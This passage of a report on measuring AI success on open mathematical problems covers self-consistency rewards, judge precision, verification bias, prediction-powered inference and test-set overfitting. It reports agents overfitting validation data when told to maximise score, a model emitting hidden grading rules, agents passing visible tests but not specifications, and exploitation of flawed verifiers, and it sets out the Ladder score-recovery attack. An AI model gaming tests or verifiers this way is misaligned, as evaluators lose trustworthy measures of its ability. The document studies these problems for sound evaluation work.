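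*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes reducing such distractions by grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately. This helps with features such as a random word, but not with distinguishing what a model knows from what it expects a certain kind of person to say. That distinction matters for open problems because experts may share a mistaken belief about a conjecture.

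### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximization* (ICM) looks for coherence in a whole set of labels. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled examples, such as proposed solutions to arithmetic problems, and search for the "true" and "false" labels with the highest score

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

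where D is the labelled set, xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. The sum measures *mutual predictability*, meaning how well the model can guess each label after seeing the others. I(D) counts logical contradictions, for instance when two solutions with different answers to the same problem are both labelled "true". The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

Mutual predictability has the same weakness as voting. If every label is "true", the model can predict each one easily. The penalty for contradictions is meant to rule out this solution, but it only works if the examples have logical relations that the researchers can specify.

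For large datasets, the model first labels everything, and the researchers' program resolves the contradictions and splits the data into parts. The program then relabels each part with a model trained on the others, resolves any new contradictions and repeats the process.

Models trained on ICM's labels matched models trained on correct labels at judging arithmetic solutions and recognising common misconceptions. They also did better than models trained on ordinary human labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful.

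However, the method fails when the concept isn't *salient*, meaning it doesn't stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues tested this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the poems or the model's training suggested that the sun was the criterion, and many other ways of sorting the poems would have been just as coherent.

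### Drawing out knowledge and scoring new answers

There is still a good case for these methods, because rewarding agreement or coherence can bring out ability a model already has. A language model is trained on a huge number of correct explanations, but its answers may not reflect them because it gets the format wrong, rambles or imitates a common mistake. Zhao and colleagues' smallest model solved 0.2% of the grade-school problems before it was trained on its own confidence and 71.1% afterwards. Since the reward contained no information about arithmetic, the model must have had most of the ability already.

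*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives this case a theoretical basis. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of all the model's behaviours under the pretrained model. The most coherent set of answers is then the one with the shortest description, given what the model learned from its training text. Preferring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid fitting noise. If the training text is a good guide to the questions, coherent answers will tend to be right. According to the paper, the full process is only partly unsupervised, because the pretrained model has learned from a vast amount of human writing.

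This is a reasonable defence of using coherence to train a model on questions that people know how to answer. It does not justify using coherence to score answers to open problems. The training text on those problems is a much poorer guide, because it contains failed attempts, partial results and experts' guesses, but usually no solution. If most experts believe a false conjecture, the most coherent answer may well be that the conjecture is true.

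A model might still solve an open problem by combining facts it already knows, and a coherence method might help it find the right combination. But the method could also lead it to a plausible but wrong argument, and the score wouldn't distinguish the two. In Google DeepMind's sweep of the Erdős problems, most of the answers that passed the agent's own review were fundamentally flawed.

Researchers know that TTRL raised accuracy on AIME, and that longer training ruined accuracy in other cases, only because they had external answer keys. If Shafayat and colleagues had only had the reward curve, their model would have seemed to be at its best just as it stopped solving problems.

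An evaluator can therefore use self-consistency to choose which answers to check, but shouldn't report it as a success rate. This also applies to comparisons between models. If one model agrees with itself 80% of the time on open problems and its successor 90%, the newer model may be better, or it may give the same wrong answers more consistently.

### Checks that use external labels

Evaluators who still want to use such a measure can test it on an *anchor set*, a collection of problems that have trusted external labels and are kept out of training. They can compute the measure on these problems and check how often high-agreement answers are correct. Recently solved research problems would make better anchors than school competition problems, because how well agreement predicts correctness may depend on difficulty.

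Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to be more certain of each word it wrote. Over 80 steps, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 59.1% to 78.8%, while its accuracy on the harder AIME 2025 fell from 50.0% to 30.8%. The AIME set is small, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but someone who tested the model only on MATH500 would have missed it.

Evaluators can also plant errors. They might take 50 proofs that referees have accepted, make a copy of each with a changed sign or a missing assumption, and ask the model to review all 100. Suppose it approves 45 of the originals and 40 of the altered copies. If 5% of real submissions are correct, its approval would raise the probability that a proof is correct from 5% to only 5.6%. Passing this test would not be enough to show that a model's self-review is trustworthy, since planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own. For methods such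 as CCS, evaluators can instead plant an irrelevant feature, as Farquhar and colleagues did with random words, and check whether the probe picks it up.

Anyone who trains on a self-consistency reward also needs a rule for when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, accuracy on their other tests was also close to its best. With 174 problems and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a slow decline.

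It would be best to set the stopping rule before training begins, for example to stop after two consecutive drops in anchor accuracy and return to the best earlier version. A sudden jump in agreement or the same final answer to unrelated questions is also a good reason to stop early, and neither requires labels to detect. The absence of these signs is not a reason to continue, because a model can gradually become more consistent in its errors.

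## Estimating success rates when correct answers are rare

A trustworthy label shows whether a single answer is correct. To estimate how often a system succeeds, an evaluator also needs to know how many problems the system attempted. Announcements of AI results in mathematics have often omitted this number.

### The missing denominator

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that most of the public evidence about AI's ability to do research mathematics does not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his criticisms under four headings:

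- *Reporting bias*: developers announce successes but not failures.
- *Costs*: developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
- *Human scaffolding*: it is unclear how much mathematicians guided the system.
- *Contamination*: it is often unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

They add a fifth criticism, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Without such comparisons, it is hard to say which model is best or when models first became able to prove these results.

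The number of announced successes can be misleading because a system can collect them by attempting many problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao says current models are very good at searching long lists for easy problems, but describes the results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". A system that solves 1% of problems would produce, on average, ten solutions from a list of 1,000.

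In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, which *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes as a selection. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution, but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The announcement is therefore consistent with very different success rates. If OpenAI attempted only those ten problems, its success rate was 100% and each solution cost less than $2,000. If it spent $2,000 on each of 500 problems and solved only these ten, its success rate was 2% and each solution cost $100,000, including failed attempts.

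### Why the terms must be fixed beforehand

When OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts in October, it said it had attempted about 4,000 problems. Its advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A total disclosed afterwards is better than none, but weaker evidence than a list of problems published in advance.

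Suppose a developer attempts 1,000 problems and solves 20, or 2%. If 80 of the problems are in graph theory and the developer solves 12 of those, it could truthfully report a 15% success rate in graph theory. This would be a fair estimate if the developer had chosen graph theory before the test, but a developer who picks the best of twenty fields afterward will probably find a high rate partly by luck.

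A system is more likely to solve a problem at least once if it gets more attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 2%, 50 attempts raise that chance to 64%. A developer who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, then reports only that attempt, makes a system with a 2% success rate look reliable.

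Errors in the budget are hard to correct afterwards. Adamczewski and Bloom metered GPT-6 Astra at the wrong prices, so its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 instead of $300. They could correct the score, but not the effect on the model's behaviour. When it had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 left, and they acknowledge that a model told its true remaining budget might have worked differently.

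According to Epoch AI's page for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 conjectures (25%) by 29 October 2026. This figure isn't any model's success rate, because it pools everyone's efforts under different and mostly unknown budgets.

Even a properly measured success rate applies only to the task that was set, which here includes writing the proof in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem was 18 pages of ordinary prose, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

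### What two successes in 68 can show

An exact binomial interval gives the range of underlying success rates compatible with a model's result in the benchmark run, which was two successes for GPT-6 Astra and none for each of the other four models. It treats the 68 conjectures as independent trials with the same chance of success.

For a model with no successes, the calculation is short. If its true rate is p, the probability that it fails 68 times in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁸. This falls to 5% when

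p = 1 − 0.05^(1/68) = 0.043.

A score of zero is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.3%, at one-sided 95% confidence. The usual two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, runs from 0% to 5.3%.

For two successes, the two-sided interval runs from 0.4% to 10.2%. A model whose true success rate was at the lower end would get two or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and a model at the upper end would get two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Astra's score of 3% could come from a model that solves one such problem in 250 or one in ten.

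Epoch AI's chart shows error bars of one standard error. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.0 percentage points for Astra. For a model with 68 failures and no successes, it gives zero, which wrongly implies that the model's true success rate is certain to be zero. An exact interval avoids this problem.

The scores are weak evidence for a ranking. If five equally good models produced two successes between them on two different problems, both would come from the same model one time in five. The other four models all scored zero, but their true success rates could still differ, with one at 4% and another at 0.1%.

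Astra solved the same two problems every time it tried, which is better evidence than a single success on each that it was not just lucky. Adamczewski and Bloom would have to repeat the other models' attempts too to find out whether those models are worse at these problems, because a model with a 50% chance on each problem would fail both single attempts a quarter of the time. Even with those repeats, the comparison would favour Astra, because the two problems were chosen based on its successes.

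A much larger benchmark would help. An evaluator would need about 760 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 3% and 1% at the usual 5% significance level, if the models' successes were unrelated. About 400 would be enough in the best case, where the stronger model solves every problem the weaker one does. Bloom chose his 68 problems from only 652 open ones.

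The real uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals suggest. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one new insight could conceivably settle all seven. Bloom also picked the problems by hand, so no interval calculated from them applies to Erdős problems in general, let alone to mathematics as a whole.

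### How the base rate changes a judge's precision

The calculation so far assumes that every verdict is right. Lean's verdicts on formal proofs are almost always right, but a model judge accepts many wrong answers, and these distort the estimated success rate more when correct answers are rare.

Let b be the base rate, r the judge's recall and f its *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Correct answers that the judge accepts make up b·r of all answers, and wrong answers that it accepts make up (1 − b)·f. Therefore

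precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

The strictest judge that Nie and colleagues tested for UQ had a recall of 24.6% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers.

| Base rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| 5% | 12 | 52 | 19% |
| 2% | 5 | 54 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 55 | 2% |

The judge is the same in every row, so its approval always multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by r/f, about 4.5 here. At a base rate of 2%, approval raises the odds from 1:49 to only about 1:11. For half the accepted answers to be correct at that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5.5% to 0.5% with no loss of recall.

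The same arithmetic applies to human referees, even very accurate ones. Suppose a referee accepts every correct proof and only 1% of the wrong ones. If 2% of all submitted proofs are correct, about a third of the proofs the referee accepts are wrong, and the apparent success rate is about 3%.

It is tempting to run the formula in reverse and infer the base rate from the share of answers that a judge accepts. If that share is a, then

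b = (a − f)/(r − f).

This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on open problems as on the problems used to test it. In UQ, Nie and colleagues' o3 judge accepted about 11.3% of wrong answers and 34.4% of correct ones on exam questions, but only 193 of 4,000 answers (4.8%) on open questions. From these figures, the formula gives a base rate of −28%, which is impossible, so at least one of the two error rates must have changed. The questions were different, and so were some of the models answering them.

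### When nobody checks the rejected answers

Experts have to grade some of a judge's verdicts on open problems to learn how well it performs on them. They usually grade only the answers it accepted, since these are the most likely to be correct. This shows the judge's precision but not its recall, and the success rate depends on both. Statisticians call the resulting error *verification bias*.

The bias can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each give 40 correct answers, but the judge accepts only half of the first model's and a quarter of the second's, perhaps because the second model writes in an unfamiliar style. Experts who check every accepted answer will confirm 20 successes for the first model and 10 for the second. The first model will appear twice as good, even though the two did equally well and every confirmation is right.

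The remedy is to grade a random sample of the rejected answers too. Suppose the judge accepts 150 of a model's 1,000 answers and rejects the other 850. Experts grade all 150 accepted answers and find 12 correct, so precision is 8%. They also grade 100 randomly chosen rejected answers and find none correct.

They might conclude that the judge missed nothing, but 100 failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3.0%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Applied to all 850 rejected answers, that is about 25 correct ones. The judge's recall could therefore be as low as 12/(12 + 25), or about 32%, and the model's success rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.7%. (An exact calculation that allows for the sample being a sizeable part of the 850 gives 23 missed answers and a recall of 34%.)

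If the sample had contained one correct answer, the best estimate of the number missed would have been 8.5 instead of zero, and estimated recall would have been 59% instead of 100%. The upper limit on missed answers would have risen to about 40, so recall could have been as low as 23%. Because one proof can change the results this much, the audit is too small to support a precise estimate.

For an audit to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the experts would have to grade about 450 of the 850 rejected answers and find none correct. The grading would take about 675 working days at First Proof's rate of a day and a half of refereeing per submission.

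Experts can find correct answers that the judge rejected faster by concentrating on borderline cases, but this is a poor way to rule out a large number of missed ones. Suppose the judge votes three times on each answer, and 100 of the 850 rejected answers received one favourable vote. The experts grade 60 of these and 40 of the other 750. If they find three correct answers among the 60, each represents 100/60 answers, so the estimate for the borderline group is five. If they find none among the 40, the larger group could still contain about 54 correct answers.

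### Learning from confirmed solutions alone

Often the only labels are positive ones. For example, a website of open problems may list the solutions mathematicians have accepted, while all other proposed solutions are either wrong or unchecked. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Charles Elkan and Keith Noto, 2008) shows how to estimate the number of unlabeled positives in such a collection under certain conditions.

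Their central assumption is that every correct answer has the same chance c of receiving a label, whatever its other features. Let x stand for an answer's observable features, such as its length, its subject and the judge's score. The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish confirmed answers from all the rest. This gives g(x), the probability that an answer with features x has been confirmed.
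2. Estimate c by averaging g(x) over confirmed answers kept out of the training. This requires features that clearly separate correct answers from wrong ones.
3. Divide. Since g(x) is c times the probability that the answer is correct, that probability is g(x)/c.

If 12 answers have labels and c is 0.5, the collection contains about 24 correct answers.

The assumption fails in mathematical discovery because people don't choose at random which proofs to check. They check short proofs before long ones, famous problems before obscure ones, and answers a judge has accepted before those it has rejected. Tao notes that the Erdős Problems website holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number remain unchecked because no expert has yet volunteered.

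The error can be large. Suppose there are 60 correct answers, 20 short and 40 long, and experts confirm 10 of the short ones and 2 of the long ones. Even with a perfect classifier, g(x) is 0.5 for the short correct answers and 0.05 for the long ones. Averaging over the 12 confirmed answers gives c = (10 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.05)/12 = 0.425. The method then estimates 12/0.425, or about 28 correct answers, less than half the real number. It gives each long correct answer only a 12% chance of being right and each short one a 118% chance. A probability above 100% is a sign of the error, but with a less accurate classifier, every estimate could easily fall below 100%.

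The requirement in the second step is also hard to meet. An evaluator with features that clearly separated correct proofs from wrong ones would have little need for the method. Checking proofs at random would satisfy the assumption about labels, but it would also produce negative labels, and the evaluator could then estimate the success rate directly.

### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

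*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small random sample of expert labels with a machine's predictions for a much larger set, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. For open problems, the predictions would be a model judge's verdicts.

Suppose experts grade L answers chosen at random, and another U answers have only the judge's verdict. Let z be 1 if the experts accept an answer and 0 if they don't, and let g be the same for the judge. The estimated success rate, in the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

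θ = (λ/U) · Σ g + (1/L) · Σ (z − λg),

where the left-hand sum covers the ungraded answers and the right-hand sum covers the graded ones. The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. If λ is 0, the formula is simply the experts' acceptance rate.

Suppose λ is 1 and experts grade 200 of 10,000 answers. The judge accepts 6% of the 9,800 ungraded answers. Of the 200 graded answers, it accepts 12 and the experts accept 4, so it overestimates the success rate on those answers by 8/200, or 4 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 6% − 4% = 2%.

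The corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased. The graded answers are a random sample, so the judge's expected acceptance rate is the same in both groups, and the two terms containing λ cancel on average. But the estimate can still vary a lot from one sample to the next, and a poor judge adds variation.

The strict UQ judge would add a great deal. The table shows the standard error of the estimate for this example, assuming a true success rate of 2%. It also includes a hypothetical strong judge with 90% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate.

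| Judge | Experts alone (λ = 0) | Full weight (λ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict UQ judge | 0.99 points | 1.85 points | 0.98 points |
| Strong judge | 0.99 points | 0.61 points | 0.55 points |

Giving the UQ judge's verdicts full weight nearly doubles the standard error. An estimate from 200 expert labels and 9,800 machine verdicts would then be no more precise than one from about 57 expert labels alone.

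The reason is that z − g is nonzero whenever the judge is wrong. This judge is wrong on 6.9% of answers, while only 2% of answers are correct, so its errors vary more than the quantity the evaluator wants to measure. As a rule of thumb, a judge at full weight helps only if its mistakes are rarer than correct answers, which is hard to achieve on open problems.

A suitably smaller weight λ keeps the variance no higher than with expert labels alone. Angelopoulos's *PPI++* (2023) describes a way to choose λ automatically from the data. For the UQ judge, the best value is about 0.07, so the judge has almost no effect on the estimate, and its 9,800 verdicts add about as much information as three extra expert labels. With the strong judge, the best weight makes 200 expert labels as informative as about 640.

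None of this corrects for experts who choose which answers to grade. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, found that every method they examined, including one that uses only expert labels, is biased when the chance of a missing label depends on the unseen outcome. They also warn against using the same labels both to train the predictor and to correct it, because this makes the confidence intervals too narrow. An evaluator who adjusts a judge's prompt until the judge matches 200 expert verdicts should therefore collect new verdicts for the correction.

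The usual confidence intervals for this method also rely on large-sample approximations, which are poor when the experts have found only a few correct answers. With a true rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 contains four correct answers on average and none about 2% of the time. For a judge as weak as UQ's, an evaluator would do better to report the exact binomial interval from the expert labels, which is about 0.5% to 5% for four correct answers in 200.

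## How repeated scoring makes a held-out test set unreliable

The confidence intervals in the previous section assume that the developer settled on a model before the test. In practice, developers score many versions and keep the ones that do well. Each score leaks a little information about the held-out test set, even if nobody reads the items in it.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of image recognition, defines *test-set overfitting* as the gap between a model's accuracy on the test set and its accuracy on the population the test items come from. The overfitting is *adaptive* if developers cause it by using earlier scores to choose their next model.

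### Choosing the best of many equal systems

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a system, and each would solve exactly half the problems in a very large population. The developer scores all of them on the same 100 hidden problems. The scores vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the highest score is 62.5% on average. A developer who reports only that score overstates the version's ability by an average of 12.5 points.

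The table shows the average best score on 100 problems, assuming that the versions succeed or fail independently.

| Versions scored | Each truly solves 50% | Each truly solves 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 66.1% | 7.8% |

When success is rare, as it is on open problems, repeated scoring inflates the best score by fewer percentage points but by a larger proportion. The best of 100 versions appears three times as good as it is.

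Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, which leaves less room for luck. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses the example of 27 versions, the number of Llama 4 variants Meta privately tested before one release. In the paper's scenarios, choosing the best of 27 related versions requires the same correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. The exact number depends on how similar the versions are, which outsiders can't observe.

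### Recovering answers from scores

A determined participant can do much better than picking a lucky version. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit many lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list has slightly more right answers than expected by chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 100 questions and 100 random lists, the final submission would score about 70%, but the participant would still score 50% on new questions.

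Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. An ordinary leaderboard showed a large improvement, but the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

The attack would work on any test that accepts short guesses and returns an exact score, such as a hidden set of conjectures that a model only has to call true or false, but nobody could use it to produce a proof.

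### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what participants learn from each submission. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance and follows these steps:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the last published score by more than the margin, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

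With a margin of 5 points, four submissions might go as follows:

| Submission | Score on the hidden items | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 40% |
| 2 | 44% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 45% |
| 4 | 49% | 45% |

The participant can't tell whether submission 4 was better or worse than submission 3, so can't exploit a difference of two points that may be luck. Because each change has to exceed the margin, the published score can change only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. This limits how many different sequences of scores a participant could see, and therefore how many models could result from them. The evaluator can then bound the error almost as if the participant had chosen all those models in advance.

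Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability and a suitable margin, the published score differs from the true score of the best submission so far by at most an amount of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

where n is the number of hidden items and k is the number of submissions. Under the attack described above, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with √(k/n). The Ladder's bound grows much more slowly with k and holds however cleverly the participant uses earlier scores.

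The proof assumes that the items are independent random draws from one population. If the evaluator runs a separate Ladder for each team, the proof also assumes that nobody has more than one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone has ten accounts, the evaluator needs ten times as many items.

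Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically with a statistical test. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so the protection did little harm in that contest.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method that uses two sets of data. The developer can examine the training set freely but can reach the hidden set, or *holdout*, only through a program called Thresholdout. The evaluator sets a threshold and a budget, and the program handles each question, such as "How accurate is this model?", as follows:

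1. Compute the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than roughly the threshold, return the training-set answer.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout answer with a little random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that a developer can't find the exact point at which its response changes.

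Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 80% on the training set and 78% on the holdout, the developer sees 80% and learns only that the two scores are close. A model that scores 90% on the training set and 75% on the holdout has overfitted the training set. In that case the developer might see 76%, and the budget falls by one.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value until the budget runs out. The developer can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. Like the Ladder, the method assumes that the holdout was drawn independently and at random from one population.

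It also needs a training set that resembles the holdout, and no such set exists for open problems. An evaluator could use solved problems for training, but these are probably easier on average. A model's scores on the two sets would then differ even without overfitting, and the budget would soon run out.

### What the guarantees are worth on 100 problems

For 100 problems and 100 submissions, the Ladder's error bound is (ln(10,000)/100)^(1/3), or about 0.45, ignoring constants. A published score of 50% could then mean a true score anywhere from 5% to 95%. With the constants included, Blum and Hardt's theorem gives an error of up to 0.73 at 95% confidence and with the best choice of margin. Reducing the bound without constants from 0.45 to 0.05 would take about 130,000 problems.

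A better algorithm could not close most of this gap. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even if the participant fixes all the submissions in advance. For 100 problems and 100 submissions, this bound is about 0.21, again ignoring constants.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter version of the Ladder that tells the developer only whether each submission beat the previous best. This version allows 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. With 5,000 test items, the paper's simplest 95% bound on the error is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 items, the same formula gives 17 and 33 points.

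The reusable holdout does no better. Under the explicit conditions in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, an evaluator needs about 1.4 million holdout items to answer 100 questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence with a budget of one. The constants are probably far larger than necessary, but even without them the formula gives about 760 items.

These are worst-case guarantees, and either method might work better in practice. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

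An evaluator with 100 hard problems therefore has to limit access to them. The safest rule is to score each system once, after the developer has chosen it using other problems. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar separation for developers who try many prompts. They use one part of the data to weight the candidates and a different part to compute the reported score. Splitting a small set this way makes the score less precise. Using 50 problems instead of 100 raises the standard deviation of a 50% score from 5 percentage points to 7.1.

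### How much overfitting occurs in practice

Early studies found less damage than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used collections of labelled images, following the original procedures closely. Models did worse on the new images, but newer models lost less than older ones, with each percentage point of progress on an old test corresponding to more than one point on the new one. Years of tuning to the old test sets should have produced the opposite pattern, because the developers of newer models had had more time to tune them. The study therefore attributes the drop to slightly harder images.

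Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, shows a public score during each contest and ranks the entrants on separate data at the end. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings across more than one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In one exception, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public ranking in a contest on Higgs boson data fell to eighth in the final ranking. It had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

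The results may be mild partly because competing models make similar predictions, so a hundred submissions amount to far fewer independent tries, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that developers who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are, in effect, already following the Ladder.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether AI agents overfit when they do the research themselves. Agents based on Claude developed models for eight tasks, most of which had 5,000 to 50,000 validation items. When the agents saw only scores, or only whether a model had improved, results on the validation data stayed close to results on unseen data. In a separate stress test, the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation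 result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

Large test sets explain much of the lack of overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle. The highest-scoring of 100 equally good versions scores only about 1.8 points too high on 5,000 items, compared with 12.5 points on 100 items. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are therefore weak evidence that a test with 68 problems can be reused safely.

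Recent tests of language models have found larger drops. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test, so that they referred to their subject indirectly. The average accuracy of six older models fell by 7.0 points overall, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on modified versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

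Some of these drops may have occurred because the reworded or modified tasks were harder, rather than because of overfitting. The ImageNet study addressed this by checking whether better models kept their lead. Here Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, which suggests some overfitting, but two models are too few to show a pattern.

Test content may also have entered the training data directly, which is contamination rather than adaptive overfitting. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro output apparent hidden grading rules that nothing in its instructions or earlier tool results had revealed. Its predecessor did so on one task. An automatic judge made these counts, so they may contain errors. The evidence is stronger for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. When researchers let it keep generating text after it had answered a question, it reproduced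 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval along with their reference solutions, including a typo in one case. When they gave no credit for items it could reproduce, its average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among four models.

Choosing among private versions of a model also affects public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test several models privately and submit only the best score. In its simulation, testing ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale. In experiments on the real site, submitting several entries could raise the top score even when the models were identical.

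But selection is not always the main problem. On another leaderboard, Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next-ranked model. In 391 of them, the difference was too small to be statistically significant, even before correcting for hidden versions.

### Verifiers as training signals

An open problem has no answer to leak until someone solves it, but if it comes with a verifier, a developer may be able to query the verifier millions of times. HorizonMath's verifiers are public, and anyone can run Lean on a formal conjecture. A developer can use the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, or have a program propose answers and keep improving the ones that score best.

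How much the developer learns depends on what the verifier returns. If it only accepts or rejects submissions, and rejects them all, a million queries provide almost no guidance. A verifier that measures partial success is much more informative. For the Hadamard problem, it could report how many pairs of rows agree in exactly half their positions, and a search program could keep any change that raised this count.

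If the verifier is exact, this kind of search is a legitimate way to do mathematics, because any answer the verifier accepts is a real solution. But it changes what the result shows about the model. A system that finds a matrix after a billion verifier calls may simply have had a larger budget than its competitors, and a model trained on one problem's verifier may be no better at any other problem. Evaluators therefore need to count verifier calls as part of the budget. FrontierMath Erdős limits them indirectly by capping the time and money for each attempt.

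If the verifier has flaws, repeated queries will tend to expose them. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in 10,000 wrong answers. That error rate would be excellent for checking a single submission, but a system that tries 10,000 different wrong answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming independent errors. Training makes this worse because it rewards the model for producing more answers like those that passed. The problem can occur even with Lean, since a system that searches a long list of formal conjectures will probably solve the misformalized ones first.

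Software developers have a similar problem with automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. It withholds other tests that combine the features, as a real user would. An agent that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has learned to satisfy the tests rather than the specification. An evaluator of open problems could similarly keep a second, independently written verifier private and run it only on final answers. This would catch mistakes peculiar to the public verifier, but not a misstatement of the problem that both verifiers share.

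Open problems also stop being useful as tests sooner than ordinary test items do. Researchers scored models on the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade, but one published solution ends an open problem's use as a test of discovery. Even if an evaluator withholds the solution and reports only that a model has disproved a conjecture, other developers learn that the problem is within reach and that they should look for a counterexample. Reporting only the total number of solved problems would reveal less, but mathematicians could not check the solutions until the evaluator released them.

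## Who keeps a frozen test set, and how it is corrected

Limits on repeated scoring only work if somebody enforces them. This is the job of the *custodian*, the person or organisation that holds a test set and decides who may use it. The custodian of a *frozen* set also keeps the questions, answers and grading rules unchanged, so that people can compare scores from different months.

Four other parties usually take part. Authors write the problems, a funder pays for them, a developer has its model tested, and an auditor checks the problems and the custodian's work. Conflicts tend to arise when one organisation has two of these roles:

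- *Funder and tested developer*: the company can ask for early access to the problems, or for a say in what the custodian discloses.
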